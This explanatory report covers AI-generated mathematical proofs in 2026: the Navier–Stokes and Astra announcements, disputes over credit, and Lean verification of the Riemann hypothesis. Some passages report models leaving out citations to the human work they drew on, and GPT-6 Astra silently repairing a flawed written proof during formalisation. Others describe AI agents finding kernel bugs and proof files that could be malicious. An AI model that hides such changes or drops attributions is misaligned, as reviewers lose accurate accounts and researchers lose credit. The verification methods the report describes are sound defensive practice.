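A different model has since come close to the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers ran on the problem without internet access. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The model was in public use before OpenAI's announcement, so its training data is unlikely to have included the answer. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and even a hint of that in the instructions would have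 helped the model considerably.

The disproof was also useful to mathematicians. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June, thirteen days after the unit distance announcement, a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 people wrote it over the following eight months. The working group's members had "extremely varied" attitudes to AI, according to Silicon Reckoner (2026), a blog that followed the drafting. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

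The paper describes five threats. AI systems produce plausible but unreliable arguments faster than reviewers can deal with them. AI output often doesn't cite the human work it draws on. Hiring and funding may come to reward the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of researchers who have no access to the best systems or don't want to use them. Companies announce results through press releases and blog posts, often without a paper. Mathematicians may start to choose problems because AI can solve them rather than because the problems matter.

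The passage on announcements criticizes companies for seeking publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. It argues that this exaggerates what the tools did and plays down the human work behind them. It also objects to companies using success at particular mathematical tasks as evidence of a product's general reasoning ability.

OpenAI's May announcement only partly fits this description. The company published a full proof and had it checked first. But it also argued in the same post that the abilities shown would be useful in biology, physics and medicine, which is the kind of inference the paper questions.

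The demands on companies are brief. Anyone working with industry should at least meet the standards that mathematicians expect of each other, and employees should be free to speak openly about company policy. Those standards appear in the advice to individual mathematicians, who should disclose the tools and computing they used, take responsibility for both the proof and its citations, actively look for the sources behind an AI's ideas, and admit in print when they can't identify them. The advice to mathematical organisations is that press releases and blog posts can supplement peer review but not replace it, and that authors should be able to keep their work out of training data.

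These standards are reasonable, but nobody can enforce them on OpenAI. Unlike the scientists bound by the Ingelfinger rule, it doesn't need a journal. It does need respected mathematicians to work for it and check its results, which gives the profession a little leverage.

### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers topics from sphere packing in high dimensions to the security of encryption, and includes solutions to three Erdős problems. OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text by which it charges for a model's work) cost about $2,000 for all ten results.

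The evidence this time was a 249-page manuscript and a Lean file for each result. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. The ten formal theorems are therefore proved, but a Lean check has limits. For example, it covers the formal file and not the manuscript.

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) called this "a decent level of transparency" but wanted to see the prompts. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success, which makes the price hard to interpret. In the First Proof test, ProofCouncil spent the most, $951, on a problem it failed to solve. If Astra solved one in ten of the problems it tried, at similar cost for each, the ten results would have cost about $20,000 in total. That would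 still be cheap, but it would change our estimate of the model's reliability.

Outsiders couldn't run the model either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), but the released model may not behave like the internal version.

### The charge of misconduct

OpenAI said the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists in two of the fields disagreed within days.

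Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's manuscript presented it as new. He accused the company of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said this pointed to research misconduct.

The other complaint concerned groups, which are sets of objects that combine according to fixed rules, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning roughly that finite structures can approximate it as closely as you like. Astra's proof shows that some are not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned at first, but he and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the manuscript, and he blamed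 the company's "big PR machine" for the claim about a decade without progress. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI changed the sentence about progress. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the manuscript that week.

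The original sentence was misleading, though OpenAI had the partial defence that neither of the earlier papers had produced a non-sofic group. The missing credit in the sphere-packing chapter is more serious. Miller's word "deliberate" goes further than the evidence, since models routinely leave out citations without being told to, and carelessness seems a fairer description than misconduct. But the problem was known by August. Wood had complained about it in the paper that accompanied OpenAI's own May announcement, and the First Proof referees had documented it in June in solutions from OpenAI's own model. A company that publishes a model's proof after those warnings has to do the literature search itself.

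Readers also had little chance of tracing the ideas independently. In May OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought, and Wang could guess from it which papers the model had used. In August the company published a narration that the model wrote afterwards, based on reasoning that OpenAI kept private.

OpenAI and the Leiden Declaration also disagree about authorship. The declaration reserves credit for people. OpenAI wrote that it respected the signatories' concerns, but that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would be misleading. Both call for a person or a company to answer for errors, and OpenAI accepted that responsibility. Naming the AI as the source of a proof is honest but incomplete, because it doesn't give Miller his credit.

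### A reversed condition in print

An audit of the August results, posted later as a preprint, found and repaired a reversed condition in one of the printed proofs. A small slip of this kind can make an argument fail completely. A short step in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026), a paper on a subject related to one of OpenAI's ten chapters, illustrates this.

Two players who can't talk to each other play n copies of a game at once, and their chance of winning all n is p. The proof needs a small group of copies such that, if the players win all of those, they win each of the others with probability at least 1 − ε. The group starts empty. Copies are added one at a time, each chosen because the players' chance of winning it, given that they win every copy already in the group, is below 1 − ε, until no such copy remains.

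Each addition multiplies the chance of winning the whole group by less than 1 − ε. That chance can never fall below p, because winning every copy includes winning the group. So the process must stop after at most

log(1/p) ÷ −log(1 − ε) additions.

If p is 1% and ε is 10%, this is 43 copies, however large n is.

With "above" in place of "below", the players are very likely to win each copy that joins the group, so the chance of winning the whole group may hardly fall, and nothing limits the group's size. When the process does stop, the remaining copies are the ones the players are less likely to win, which is the opposite of what the proof requires. A specialist would probably see what the writer meant and correct it easily, but a student who trusted the text would be stuck.

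Because the formal theorem was checked in Lean, an error of this kind in the manuscript casts no doubt on it. But mathematicians learn a method from the written version, and they were already building on these results. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026), a preprint from October, cites OpenAI's chapter on quantum games along with newer work on the same question.

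## The Navier–Stokes announcement of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, five weeks after the ten Astra results, OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the others. OpenAI released Lean files along with its paper, so the theorem is proved. People have since argued about whether the theorem answers the question mathematicians cared about, and how OpenAI came to prove it in less than four days, just after hearing a rumour that somebody else had succeeded.

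### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity. The left-hand side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The second equation means fluid can't pile up anywhere.

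The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, which can concentrate motion into smaller and smaller regions. Viscosity spreads the motion out again. The problem is whether viscosity always prevents a blowup, in which a flow that starts out smooth reaches infinite speed at some point within a finite time. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* compares a blowup to a tiny tornado suddenly appearing in your coffee. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so a blowup would have no immediate practical consequences, but it would mean that the equations sometimes stop describing a fluid.

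Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official problem, listed four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. According to statements A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in either unlimited space or space that repeats periodically. According to C and D, a flow can break down in those two settings, and an outside force is allowed if it is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order. A and C could therefore both be true, because flows might always stay smooth without an outside force and still break down under some smooth force.

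*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI's system proved statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's energy stays finite, but its greatest speed grows without limit.

### The layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Allowing a force changes the task a good deal, because you can write down any incompressible flow, including one that blows up, and calculate from the equations what force it would need. That force usually blows up too, so the task is to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and friction all become infinite but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

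Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, had spent several years on this approach. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, outlined it on his blog in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa start with a smooth flow and the force it needs, then add a small, rapidly varying ripple. The original flow amplifies the ripple exponentially but is barely affected by it, as Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon. Shortly before the blowup time, the ripple becomes dominant and starts to amplify a still finer one. With infinitely many layers, the velocity becomes singular. If each ripple almost satisfies the equations by itself, it needs only a tiny additional force.

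A sum of tiny forces can still be rough. Suppose the nth additional force is a wave with frequency 10ⁿ and height 10⁻²ⁿ. Each derivative multiplies the wave's height by roughly its frequency, so the first derivatives have size 10⁻ⁿ and their sum is finite. But the second derivatives all have size 1, so their sum diverges, and the total force has one derivative but not two. For the total force to be smooth, the heights must shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows.

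In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used such layers to produce a blowup in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The force they used had slightly less than one and a half derivatives. They and Fan Zheng then extended the method to fluids with a weakened form of viscosity, according to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026).

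Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working on this programme about a year before the announcement, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force.

### OpenAI's vortex

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* also relies on a carefully chosen force and on amplified ripples at finer and finer scales, but there the ripples have a different job. The blowup comes from a single vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and leaves along it, while the core of the vortex gets thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup and h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, then approximately

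radius ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2 − h), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − h).

The energy of the core is proportional to speed² × radius² × height, which is τ^(1/2 − 3h). When the remaining time τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the speed rises by slightly more than that, but the energy falls by nearly 100. The speed can become infinite because the volume of the fast region shrinks even more quickly.

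The core and the flow far outside it nearly satisfy the equations without any force, but in the ring where they join, the force needed would become infinite. The proof therefore adds two families of short pulses in the ring. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which grows by taking energy from neighbouring layers of fluid that move at different speeds, until viscosity damps it out. While it lasts, the pulse carries momentum to where the vortex lacks it. Further corrections remove the remaining imbalance and leave a smooth force.

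Outside mathematicians have since worked through the argument. Lei and Ren (2026), both at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave their own complete version on 27 November in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*.

### The objection to the force

Many experts were disappointed that the result included an outside force. On 21 September, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quoted Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago as saying that the Clay problem was settled, "but the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not." Most specialists leave the force out because they want to know whether a fluid can break down by itself. Córdoba replied that including a force makes complete sense because every known fluid is subject to one.

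The force in OpenAI's method is much stranger than gravity. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the method cannot work without a contrived force. This is apparently the theorem by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol that Lei and Ren cite. According to the theorem, a shrinking vortex of this kind stays smooth under certain bounds if the force is analytic in space, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. Zero force and uniform gravity are both analytic.

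A function can be smooth without being analytic. The standard example is e^(−1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0. All its derivatives are zero there, so its power series is zero, but the function is positive everywhere else. OpenAI's force is flat in the same way at the point of the blowup.

However, Lei and Ren showed that an arbitrarily weak force is enough if the fluid is already moving suitably at the start. They take a moment just before the blowup as the starting time and magnify the region around it, where the force is almost zero. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) proves that for a fluid starting from rest, every smooth force has another one arbitrarily close to it that causes a blowup, under a measure of closeness that gives fairly little weight to fine ripples. This does not mean such forces are likely. For comparison, every number has fractions arbitrarily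 close to it, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is practically never a fraction.

The complaint that this is "the wrong problem" is therefore unfair to the proof, which establishes exactly what Fefferman wrote down, but it is a fairer criticism of the announcement. OpenAI's opening paragraphs stated that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time, and the announcement did not mention the force until the section describing the result.

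On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no force, together with a Lean formalisation. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy, which differs from OpenAI's. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact one exists close to it. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported the day after the release that they had not yet released a numerical calculation that the 79-page paper depends on. If so, outsiders could not yet repeat that part of the work.

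### From the rumour to the release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster have a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium Problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started |
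| 6 September | GPT-6 Astra completes the Lean version after another 17 hours, and OpenAI talks to Buckmaster |
| 8 September, 03:58 UTC | Buckmaster posts his and Alpöge's results with a statement about OpenAI's conduct |
| 8 September, 17:20 UTC | OpenAI posts a link to its paper |

OpenAI's staff steered the agents throughout. They asked some groups to prove statements A and B and others to prove C and D. They also set some easier problems, including the blowup question for the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems, showed them the Euler proof and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the best ideas between groups. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the work. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

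The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI told reporters on a call that it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company also said it used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, which is more than it disclosed in August. Over half of the tokens therefore went to other problems, and the only other solution it reported was for Euler. It did not name all the problems, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

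The press call caused some confusion about what was public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had published Lean files, whereas OpenAI had described its result on the call without publishing a proof. The part about OpenAI was out of date when the article appeared at 20:03 UTC, because the company had posted the link to its paper nearly three hours earlier. The delay of a few hours between the call and the paper was still much shorter than the 18 days between the Utah press conference and the cold fusion paper.

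### Who solved which Euler problem

Press accounts also disagreed about the Euler equations. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* credited Alpöge and Buckmaster with resolving the unforced version. This was a misreading of OpenAI's statement that "they" had resolved it, in which "they" meant OpenAI's agents.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's September manuscript is titled *Blowup for the Euler equations with smooth forcing*. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (Zheng, 2026) explains OpenAI's proof and states its theorem for the equations with no force.

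| Equations | Outside force | Who proved blowup | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 8 September (UTC) |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, in a new proof | 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told reporters that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Based on Zheng's account, that claim seems too strong. OpenAI's proof shares Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's basic plan of adding oscillating layers to a smooth flow, with each layer preparing the next. The big difference is that every stage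 of OpenAI's proof solves the equations exactly, with no force, which is harder to arrange.

### What Buckmaster and OpenAI say happened

Both sides agree that OpenAI began work after hearing a rumour that came from Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. OpenAI says it heard only that two Millennium Problems had been solved, and realised later whom the rumour was about. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and were curious whether OpenAI's models could too.

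*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the central passages of the statement Buckmaster posted with the results. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI on 6 September when it had sent the first prompt, and eventually learned that it had done so after information about his work reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions, where he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

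He also alleged that, during the calls, Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge off a paper about the result because Alpöge works for Anthropic, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* adds that OpenAI offered Buckmaster sole authorship of a paper acknowledging that its model had found the proof, but he declined.

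OpenAI says that in the same conversations it offered to release the results together and to recognise the pair's priority. It says it also offered to show them its prompts and, later, the proof. It does not mention Alpöge's authorship or the remark about Buckmaster's career. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler result. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility.

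Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had solved the forced version. Almost nobody else was working on it, and he didn't think a model given only the problem statement would choose that route within days. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the official problem includes the forced version in statements C and D, and OpenAI assigned agents to all four statements. The unforced Euler proof also suggests that the model could do work of this quality without the pair's drafts.

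The dates don't rule out that OpenAI trained its new model on Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts. They had their Euler proof by 15 August, and training began on 28 August. Whether their drafts could have entered the training data depends partly on what kind of account they used. Axios reported that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' conversations by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. As in Mestre's dispute with Anthropic later that month, outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

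The rumour may have mattered more than any draft, because a company that believes a famous problem has just been solved has a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it that week.

### The missing citations

More is known about OpenAI's reliance on published work. The first version of its paper listed 16 references, including one by Buckmaster on a different question but none by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The next day Riehl (2026), a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, reported from archived copies that OpenAI had replaced the file at 19:09 UTC on 8 September, and that the original was a page shorter and did not cite either man. The page counts support her account. The first version has 165 pages, while Lei and Ren's earlier paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), lists a 166-page manuscript.

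OpenAI therefore made the correction within two hours of posting the link. But mathematicians had complained about missing credit in May, June and August, and this time the uncredited researchers were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose programme everybody in the field associated with a forced blowup. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may well have had access to the earlier papers. The new citations credit the two researchers, but they don't show whether the agents used those papers or reached a similar strategy independently.

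In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Fefferman said he was thrilled and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the problem themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

### The prize

A Lean check is not enough to win the $1 million. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the Clay Institute requires publication in an outlet it approves. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must by then have won general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the paper on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028. In the only earlier case, it offered Grigori Perelman the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, about seven years after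 he posted his proof online.

The delay is designed for proofs that people have to read, where an error may take years to surface. It is less necessary for a theorem that a computer has checked, but it still leaves time to sort out who contributed what. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

The European Mathematical Society responded on 10 September in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). It called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and noted that its strategy was closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. It also said that the model being internal to OpenAI was a major problem for open science and equal opportunities. Only a few companies could have run the search that found the proof, although anyone can check it.

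## What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians complained about the outside force and the missing citations in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, but few of them doubted the theorem, because the company had also released a Lean version. Such files used to be rare. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now translate ordinary mathematical writing into languages such as Lean, a process called autoformalisation. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reported formalising a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours.

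A company that announces a theorem can often supply a Lean file too. Outsiders still have to check which theorem the file proves and whether the proof is complete.

### Reading the statement

A reader can skip nearly all of a Lean proof, but needs to read the final statement and every definition it uses. The kernel, a small program, has already checked every step, including the intermediate lemmas, and an odd definition used only in the intermediate steps can't make the final theorem false.

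Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to do this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post about AI-generated proofs. One of his examples is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3.

This statement looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The error is harmless here because nobody can prove the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, since a proof of the wrong statement will then pass every mechanical check.

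Short statements can also rest on long definitions. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains over 100,000 definitions that people have checked, but it doesn't cover everything. When the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

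Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean proofs to help readers who can't make these comparisons themselves.

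### Compiling the code and looking for gaps

The next step is to compile the code, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where a hostile program can do no damage. This can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

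A Lean file can compile with an incomplete proof, because Lean gives only a warning when "sorry" stands in for a proof. Someone could also add the desired theorem as an axiom and then prove it in one line. A reader can catch both problems by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the three that should appear are a form of the axiom of choice and two technical rules about when things count as equal. If any step the theorem relies on uses "sorry", the list includes a fourth axiom.

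Someone could also write a Lean file that changes what the symbols in a statement mean. The manual therefore recommends stricter checks for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The reader writes the statement in a separate file, and a program called Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Comparator then runs the kernel on the exported proof and confirms that its theorem matches the reader's statement.

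The kernel can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledged that AI agents had become very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if the version of set theory used in the proof is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, but a bug would have to get past both programs to do any harm. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

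### The Riemann hypothesis

These tools were in place when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part ½, which would tightly limit the error in estimates of how many primes there are below a given number.

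Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on the Euler equations, found the proof with Claude. He released it as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, with no accompanying paper. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of those files contain the whole claim. One defines four statements, including the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves those four and Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, which in ordinary notation is:

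if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then the real part of s is ½.

The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which is also what spoiled the Fermat example. The condition s ≠ 1 is a precaution, because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even the zeta function at s = 1, where it is infinite.

The remaining question about the statement is whether Mathlib defines ζ correctly. The refereed article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the definition and the formal hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted either to suit the proof. The project also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

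Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had most of the checks finished on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results:

| Check | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | Find errors and missing pieces | No errors in 175,187 files |
| List the axioms | Find unproved steps and added assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
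| Run every file through the kernel again | Catch proofs that bypassed the kernel during compiling | All accepted |
| Run other checkers | Catch bugs in the official kernel | nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean accepted the proof |
| Compare the statements | Confirm that the code proves the intended theorems | All five matched |

The lean4lean checker hit its step limit on five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean produced no result because it could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version could.

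At 13:55 UTC the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and two separate programs had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.

The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis but not the generalised version, for which someone had to read the release's own definitions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did so in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and explained why all five statements mean what they should. Rubinstein also compiled the code, listed the axioms, and ran the proof through the official kernel and nanoda, all without errors.

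Claude had a part in the checking too. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their tests, and Claude wrote con-leche. This would be a concern if the verification depended entirely on those runs, but the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean are older programs, and Sutherland posted the exported proof so that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the work.

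On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein compiled it and ran Comparator with six kernels, and after five hours all six had accepted it. He ran Comparator without its sandbox, which his computers did not allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

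Ordinary proofs take longer to settle than machine-checked ones. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that a person's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis also went online on 20 November. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but deciding whether an author can repair such problems usually takes an expert.

### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

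Most announcements pair the Lean file with a written proof, and readers naturally assume that checking one checks the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that it doesn't. Their simplest example is the theorem that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1.

One deliberately bad proof gives p a double root at −1 and a single root at 1. It then factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that p can't be negative because neither factor is. The factorization is wrong because the product is −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. The conclusion about the sign is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

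The three mathematicians asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof based on the correct factorisation,

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

where the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative for x ≥ −1. Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the formal proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

The usual method of autoformalisation encourages the AI to repair gaps in the written proof. The AI drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, runs it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the draft proves the theorem. If the written proof has a gap, the AI has to fill or avoid it, and may not report having done so.

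### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

Bastounis and his co-authors found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 concerns a smooth function F of two variables that repeats in both directions and has average zero. Let N be the operation of taking the rate of change in a certain fixed direction, so that N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F can be. If S(F, r) is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, the two versions are

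paper: S(N⁻¹F, m) ≤ C × S(F, m + 4)

Lean: S(N⁻¹F, m) ≤ K × S(F, m + 5)

where C and K don't depend on F. The paper's bound is stronger because it uses one derivative fewer.

The difference comes from adding up the waves that make up F, which have frequencies k. Undoing N can multiply a wave's height by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ more. If F has bounded derivatives up to order m + 4, the wave heights shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so each term of the resulting sum is at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions the number of frequencies of size about r grows like r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

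With five extra derivatives the sum is of 1/r³, which is also finite, but with three it would be of 1/r, which is infinite. Four, the number used in the paper, is therefore the smallest whole number for which this method works, and the paper's argument looks correct. The Lean version uses one more derivative than necessary because it relies on a general lemma that needs terms shrinking like 1/|k|⁴.

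None of this affects the theorem. F is smooth, so it has a fifth derivative, and the Lean proof establishes the blowup without the stronger bound. But a mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 elsewhere and needs exactly four derivatives is relying on a statement that Lean has not checked.

Another, larger mismatch occurs in a step towards proving that two solutions are identical. The Lean proof uses a different method from the paper's and reaches a different bound, which also depends on how steeply the velocity varies. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

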